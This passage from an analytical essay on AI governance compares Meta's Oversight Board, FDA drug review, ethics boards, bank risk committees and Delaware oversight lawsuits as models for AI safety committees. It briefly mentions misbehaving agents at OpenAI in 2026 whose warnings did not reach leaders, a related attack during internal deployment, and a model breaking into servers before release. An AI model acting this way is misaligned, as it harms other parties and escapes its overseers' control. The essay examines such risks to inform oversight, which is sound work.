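In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the company's US fact-checking programme, which paid outside organisations to identify false claims, and replaced it with Community Notes, in which users add context to one another's posts. Meta also removed bans on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women "household objects or property". Its software would no longer search for less severe violations. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) quotes Zuckerberg as saying the old system had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship", and notes that Meta gave no data on error rates.

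These decisions affected far more posts than all the board's rulings combined. The charter didn't require Meta to consult the board about them. The decisions also changed the rules that the board applies, since its members judge posts by Meta's policies. Members can still cite Meta's stated values and human rights commitments, but they can't restore a rule that Meta has repealed.

In April the board issued several rulings and 17 recommendations related to the changes. It said Meta had acted "hastily" in replacing fact-checking. It asked Meta to keep comparing the speed, accuracy and volume of Community Notes with those of fact-checking, to publish the results, and to report to the board every six months. At the end of 2025, Meta listed this recommendation as in progress but had committed only to "assessing feasibility".

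In November 2025 the board accepted Meta's request for an opinion on extending Community Notes beyond the United States. According to Turner, Meta asked which factors it should consider in the international launch and how to weigh them. The request therefore did not cover the decision to end fact-checking in the United States. The board published its opinion in March 2026. finanzen.at's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026), a short notice of a CNET article, reports doubts that Community Notes could effectively replace fact-checking, but Meta remained free to expand them.

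### Ranking, advertising, product design and AI

Meta's ranking software determines how many people see a post. Under its charter, the board can order Meta to restore a post but not to show it to anyone, so a restored post that the software ranks low may have few readers.

The bylaws list advertisements, groups, pages, profiles and events as things users may be able to appeal in future. They exclude private messages, fundraisers, listings on Facebook's marketplace and everything on WhatsApp unless Meta reconsiders. Meta can refer other types of content to the board, so the remit can grow quickly when the company is willing.

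The board's scope has grown in this way several times. At first users could appeal only against removals. The board later began hearing cases about posts that Meta had left up, warning screens, and posts on Threads, a third platform. In 2026 it began a trial of reviewing decisions to disable accounts. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported in June that the board thought a ban raised "serious questions" about due process. This extension is useful because users had complained about lost accounts for years, but it took more than five years to arrive and required Meta's agreement.

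The board can still only advise Meta on product design. In its five-year report, the board wrote that it had found ways to improve "a limited number of Meta's products" and that companies should consult oversight bodies early, while they are developing a feature. Early consultation would make the board's role more like that of a committee that oversees a model from the start of training, but the board currently has no right to it.

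The board can rule on AI-generated content when somebody posts it. In September 2026 it ordered Meta to remove a fake video of a British local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). This was one of two decisions that month in which the board criticised Meta's protection against deepfakes, according to MediaPost's *Oversight Board* (2026). The board also ruled in 2026 on an AI-generated video about the war between Israel and Iran (Oversight Board, *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*). Turner is generous in calling an earlier decision, on a manipulated celebrity endorsement, a "notable expansion" of the remit, because the board was still ruling on content that a user had posted and would have had the same power over a video edited by hand.

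The charter does not let the board decide how Meta trains a model, what its chatbot may tell a user in private, or whether the company publishes a model's weights. The Oversight Board (2024) features a report on its website about whether large language models stifle political speech, and it plans more work on chatbots and AI agents. That work is research and advice. If Meta had built the hypothetical model Larch, the board would have had no say over its training in March, its internal use in May or its launch in August. It could have ruled only later, if a user had posted something Larch made and somebody had appealed.

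### Defenders and critics

Defenders of the board argue that its narrow binding power lets it influence much larger decisions. The Oversight Board's *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* urges other platforms to accept similar scrutiny. None had adopted the model by December 2025.

There is good evidence that some of the board's recommendations have reached millions of people. On its advice, Meta now lets users avoid a penalty for a first, less serious offence by completing a short lesson on the rule they broke. Nearly 3 million people started the lesson in three months of 2025, and more than 80 per cent finished it. Meta also began labelling images and videos made with AI. Users viewed about 690 million labelled items on Facebook and Instagram in 29 days of October 2024, though they clicked for more information on fewer than 3 per cent. The year's 65 rulings could not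 have had a comparable effect, even counting their effect on identical posts.

The board has also got Meta to explain itself in public and to disclose a finding that a company would not normally volunteer. After a case about an Al Jazeera post, the board recommended an outside study of bias in Meta's moderation of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Meta commissioned one from the advisory body Business for Social Responsibility, which found that moderation in May 2021 appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression.

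It is less clear that binding rulings were necessary for this. Meta's duty to reply to recommendations within 60 days is separate from its duty to obey rulings, and a purely advisory body could have the same right to a reply. The rulings probably help by bringing in a steady supply of real cases and making the board harder to ignore, but Meta has no similar board without binding power to compare it with.

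Critics reply that Meta keeps every decision that matters commercially. In Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights said that moderation on Meta's platforms had got worse since the board began. He said effective oversight would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster" and have the power to change how the platforms work.

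Critics are right about the board's binding power, because Meta still controls ranking, most advertising decisions, product design and the content rules. The end of fact-checking is the clearest example. But "every decision" is an overstatement if it means that the board has no influence on valuable parts of the business, because Meta did change cross-check. The recommendation totals don't show how much influence the board has on those parts, since neither Meta nor the board sorts recommendations by how much they would cost the company.

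Meta has declined only 15 per cent of recommendations outright, which seems to favour the defenders, but the board's choice of what to recommend affects that rate. The board proposes and Meta can veto, so, as in the referendum model, the board can avoid asking for what it knows Meta will refuse. The board wrote that it had "learned to focus" on using the influence it has, which is sensible and would also keep refusals down. The number of recommendations that Meta omits or reframes rose from 16 to 26 between annual reports, which is also a reason not to rely on the low refusal rate.

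Penfrat's demand for a bigger and faster board would be expensive to meet. Deciding even 1 per cent of the 2024 appeals would have meant about 5,600 rulings, about 86 times as many as the board issued. More users would have got a remedy, but each ruling would still have covered only one post and its copies. Giving the board binding power over Meta's rules would make much more difference, but would require a charter amendment, which the trustees, the board and Meta would all have to agree to.

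## Evidence from other industries and from expert surveys

No other platform has adopted Meta's model, and only a handful of AI companies have safety committees of any kind, which is too few for a statistical comparison. Medicine, university research and banking have had oversight bodies for much longer, and researchers have counted the problems those bodies missed and compared firms with and without a committee.

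### Medicines approved before sale

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, usually based on at least two well-controlled trials. The FDA reviews products before release with advantages that no AI company's review committee has, including a large scientific staff, legal powers and independence from the company's managers.

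HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* (2017) summarises a study of safety problems that appear after FDA approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 novel medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety announcements, and found 123 such events affecting 71 medicines, or 32 per cent. Among the affected medicines, the first event came a median of just over four years after approval.

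These events don't show that reviewers were wrong about a third of the medicines. Only three were withdrawals, and doctors could respond to many of the others by prescribing more carefully. Trials are also too small to reveal rare side effects. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, most of the main trials behind FDA approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has about a 90 per cent chance of including no cases. Among a million patients, the same side effect would produce about 100 cases. Downing's team also had no way to count the harm the FDA prevented by refusing dangerous drugs, so the study can't measure how much good the review does.

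Medicines that the FDA approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. This fits Carpenter and Grimmer's model, in which a regulator under deadline pressure makes more errors. But harder applications may take longer and involve riskier drugs, which would produce the same pattern without any pressure. Medicines with the shortest reviews, under 200 days, had fewer events than the rest, so speed alone does not seem to be the cause.

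A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of the 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 (69 per cent) had a later safety action, typically within about two years. Accelerated approval lets the FDA rely on early signs of benefit. The percentage is not comparable with the one from Downing's team because it includes ordinary new warnings, which Downing's team left out. Two of the 52 drugs left the market for safety reasons.

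The FDA oversees medicines both before and after it decides whether they may go on sale. A company must submit its plans before it first tests an experimental drug on people, and the FDA can put the trial on hold. After approval, the agency can order more studies, require a new warning, restrict who may supply the drug, or begin to withdraw its approval. It allows only registered pharmacies to dispense isotretinoin, an acne treatment that can cause severe birth defects. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 new medicines approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one required study. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes a shift over the past decade towards evaluating drugs throughout their life.

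The record of drug approvals is a strong practical argument for letting a release committee reopen its approvals, since some faults will appear only among millions of users. An AI company can find and fix such faults faster than a drug company, because it can read its usage records and change a hosted model for everyone within a day. But an AI company may also update a model every few weeks, making its earlier test results out of date, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same for decades.

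The drug record can't be used to estimate *p*, the share of harm that arises before release, in the formula for focus against breadth. An experimental pill can hurt volunteers in a trial, but it can't break into another company's servers, as an AI model could before release.

### Research ethics boards and long-range effects

US universities have institutional review boards, committees that must approve most research on people before it starts. A board can require changes, refuse permission or suspend a study already under way. Its authority therefore lasts for most of a project, but federal rules sharply limit the issues it may consider.

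Under the main regulation, known as the Common Rule, boards should weigh a study's risks against its benefits, but should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. Suppose computer scientists record volunteers' voices to build software that detects depression. The board can ask whether the volunteers consented and whether the recordings are secure. It should not object on the ground that employers might one day use the software to screen job applicants, even if every member expects them to.

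There are good reasons for this restriction. The regulation's example is effects on public policy, and a board that could weigh such effects might block a study of policing or immigration because its members disliked the likely findings. Members also have no special ability to predict how others will use a discovery. But the restriction keeps boards from considering many of the harms that people worry about most in AI. Much AI research also uses existing public data and has no human participants, so a board may never review it.

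Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to cover this gap. *ESR (2021)* describes the first year, when the review applied to an AI grant programme at the university. Applicants wrote a short statement about the harm their project could do to society and how they would reduce it. A panel from different disciplines read the statements and could ask for further changes. Researchers could not receive their grant until they completed the process.

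The panel reviewed 41 proposals. Its most common concerns included harm to minority groups, data that did not represent the population, and dual use, meaning that someone could use the research to do harm. In a survey afterwards, 58 per cent of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to use it again.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one university, with no comparison group. Researchers who hope for another grant may also be polite about the process. The trial did not measure whether changes to a project's design reduced harm.

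Academic conferences have tried a similar review later in the process, when researchers submit a finished paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review (2026)* reports that in 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted several papers on condition that their authors dealt with ethical problems, and rejected one. A conference can improve how researchers describe and share their work, but it can't change research they have already done. Stanford's panel could influence a project before the work began, although it had less influence over the researchers once it released the money.

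An AI company could copy the Stanford design by requiring a review before it allocates the computing power researchers need to train a large model. Under this design, Larch, the hypothetical model, would have been reviewed in January. The requirement would probably meet more resistance than Stanford's did, because a delayed training run can cost a company far more than a delayed grant costs a university, and competitors would keep working during the delay.

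The limit on ethics boards resembles the gap OpenAI left when it moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. An ethics board has to follow the regulation, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can still act on a harm the framework omits.

### Risk committees and risk officers in banks

Banks offer the closest comparison to a board committee with a continuing remit, and there are enough of them for statistical analysis. The main difficulty is separating cause from selection. A cautious bank may be more likely to appoint a powerful risk officer and less likely to make reckless loans, in which case the officer would look effective even if he changed nothing.

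Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. They used hand-collected data on whether each company had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that officer was, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

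Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better results and less tail risk (the risk of rare but very large losses) during the crisis. The journal version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* extended the data to cover 1995 to 2010 and found that a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk the next.

To address selection, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything permanent, such as a long tradition of caution. They also allowed for past risk-taking having shaped a bank's present controls. But a bank might hire a cautious chief executive who promotes the risk officer and cuts risky lending in the same year. The index would then rise as risk fell, even though the chief executive had caused both. Their results are good evidence that strong risk management and lower risk go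 together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a better test possible because it forced some banks to change. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues used these requirements to test whether such oversight affects risk in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*.

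*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes two comparisons. The first compared banks that had to create a committee or post with banks that already had one when Dodd-Frank passed. If committees reduce risk, risk should have fallen more at the banks that had to create one. The second compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with similar banks just below it, which did not have to comply. Too few banks were near $50 billion to repeat this second test for risk officers.

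The researchers found no overall effect in data from 2005 to 2018. They ran 120 versions of the analysis, with different measures of risk. Risk was significantly lower after the change in 3 per cent of them, significantly higher in 14 per cent, and not clearly different in the rest. These results give little support to the idea that requiring a committee makes a bank safer. They also don't show that committees make banks riskier, because the 120 versions reuse the same banks and some will show an effect by chance.

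*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, found strong evidence that bank risk fell after the law passed. The fall was not due to the new committees or risk officers, but a simpler study that only compared banks before and after 2010 could easily have credited them with it. Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a summary from one of the researchers' universities, adds that banks' attention to risk rose for reasons unrelated to the two requirements.

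The Dodd-Frank study deals with selection much better than the earlier work, but its result may not apply to a company that forms a committee willingly and gives it real work. The banks that had to create a committee had previously chosen not to have one, so some may have complied only on paper and others may have had little need for it. The study also measured risk mainly by daily movements in a bank's share price, which are a poor guide to disasters that investors do not foresee.

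In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) offer a reason why a good committee might not reduce risk. A bank makes money by taking risks, and its shareholders can lose from too little risk as well as too much, so a committee that serves them well will sometimes restrain managers and sometimes encourage them. Consistent with this theory, many large and complex banks had formed committees before the law required it. The researchers found no evidence that banks with a committee took less risk or did better in the crisis. They disclose that one of them chairs a bank's board and another advises financial institutions.

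Stulz and colleagues also interviewed 20 chairs of risk committees. The chairs considered direct access to the leaders of the risk management team important. Many also dealt directly with bank regulators, often without the chief executive present, and the researchers found little sign that this caused serious tension. The interviews don't prove that direct access works, but they partly answer managers who fear that a committee with its own sources will damage relations with the company.

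The bank studies should make people sceptical of any claim that a safety committee alone makes an AI company safer. Bank committees have a broad, continuing remit, and that alone did not measurably reduce risk. Ellul and Yerramilli's index gives much of its weight to the seniority and independence of a full-time officer, so it may have captured something that the existence of a committee does not. If so, the SSC's lack of known technical staff matters more than the exact wording of its powers.

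The theory about shareholders applies less well to the SSC, whose members must put the mission first and so have no duty to encourage profitable risks. Estimating risk is also harder for them than for bank directors, who can use long records of loan losses, because there is no record of AI catastrophes.

### Blue Bell's ice cream and Boeing's aircraft

A board can also face a lawsuit for having no system to monitor its company's main risk. Many US companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts set much of the law on directors' duties. Since a 1996 decision known as Caremark, directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious problems. Shareholders rarely win these cases, because they have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement.

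In 2015 ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder sued the directors. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received several alarming test results in the years before the outbreak, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard about them.

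A lower court dismissed the claim, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell's directors had argued that inspectors visited the plants and that managers followed food safety rules. The court replied that this did not amount to a system for informing the board. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was essential to its business.

Two years later, Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors to continue. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly and that employees' safety complaints had no route to the directors. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

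Neither case reached trial. The judges had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, and decided only that they could amount to a breach of duty. The rulings are therefore better evidence of what the law requires than of what happened in either boardroom.

The US aviation regulator certified Boeing's 737 MAX before airlines flew it, but had not fully understood the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. This approval did not remove the Boeing directors' duty to monitor safety themselves.

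OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and a court could well regard the safety of their models as essential to their business. The duty applies for as long as the risk exists, so it could cover training and internal use as well as launches. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, warnings about misbehaving agents did not reach the leaders handling the response, which is the sort of failure a reporting system is supposed to prevent.

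Even so, a lawsuit like the one over Blue Bell would be harder to win against OpenAI. OpenAI has a safety committee that receives regular briefings, and courts ask whether directors tried in good faith to set up an oversight system, not whether it worked every time. Blue Bell and Boeing also operated under detailed safety rules, which made it easier to identify what their boards should have monitored. AI companies have fewer such rules, although California's SB 53 and the European Code provide some.

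These lawsuits also protect the company more than the public. Shareholders bring them on the company's behalf, and any money normally goes to the company. Somebody hurt by an AI model would need a different kind of claim. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, so enforcing its directors' duties falls mainly to the attorneys general.

### What AI experts supported in 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked specialists what AI companies should do. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a year before OpenAI created the SSC. Participants rated 50 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Twenty of the statements were optional, so fewer people answered those.

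| Practice | People who answered | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 51 | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Assess risks before training | 51 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 51 | 92.2% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Have a board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Treat major updates like new models | 51 | 80.4% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
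| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 36 | 77.8% | 8.3% | 2.8% |

Support for risk assessment before deployment was 17 percentage points higher than support for a board risk committee. Few experts opposed the committee, and much of the gap comes from those who didn't know what to think about it. Of the 33 who had a view, 30 (91 per cent) supported it, which reduces the gap to about 7 points.

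The experts supported assessment before training almost as strongly as assessment before deployment. Support was lower for treating internal use like a public release, perhaps because it is not obvious that a company should apply the same procedure to 50 of its own engineers as to 50 million customers. The survey included no questions about the reasons for people's answers.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the abstract wording probably increased agreement. It is easy to support 50 good practices at once, and participants never had to choose between a thorough release review and a broader but thinner one. They also weren't asked whether a board committee should be able to overrule the chief executive. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies. They were somewhat less keen than the others on pausing development of dangerous models, though the difference was not statistically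 significant.

When Schuett and colleagues carried out their survey, they found no AI company that appeared to have a board risk committee, which they called "a noticeable gap". OpenAI has since created one, so the survey is now mainly of historical interest, and it would be more useful to study how well such committees work.

### Outside ratings in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the newest broad outside rating of AI companies. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

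The recommendations are more informative than the grades because some of them concern particular powers. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. It said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. After such a change, a committee may keep its formal powers, but it can no longer cite the company's promise when it asks for a pause.

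The grades are averages of the opinions of expert reviewers, who could choose how much weight to give each indicator and relied largely on public documents. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, which may partly explain their low marks. A company with an active but secretive committee could score lower than one that publishes an impressive policy and doesn't follow it.

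The institute has also campaigned for slower AI development, and one of the seven reviewers founded Encode, a critic of OpenAI. That doesn't make the grades wrong, and the panel was hard on every company, including the leader. But nobody has yet shown that companies with better grades have fewer accidents, and this would be difficult to test with only nine companies and few publicly known accidents.

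In July, the month of the Hugging Face attack, the institute published a recommendation that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use instead of afterwards. The advice soon looked well judged, but following it might not have prevented the attack, because the main model was still in testing and an assessment before broad internal use could have come too late.
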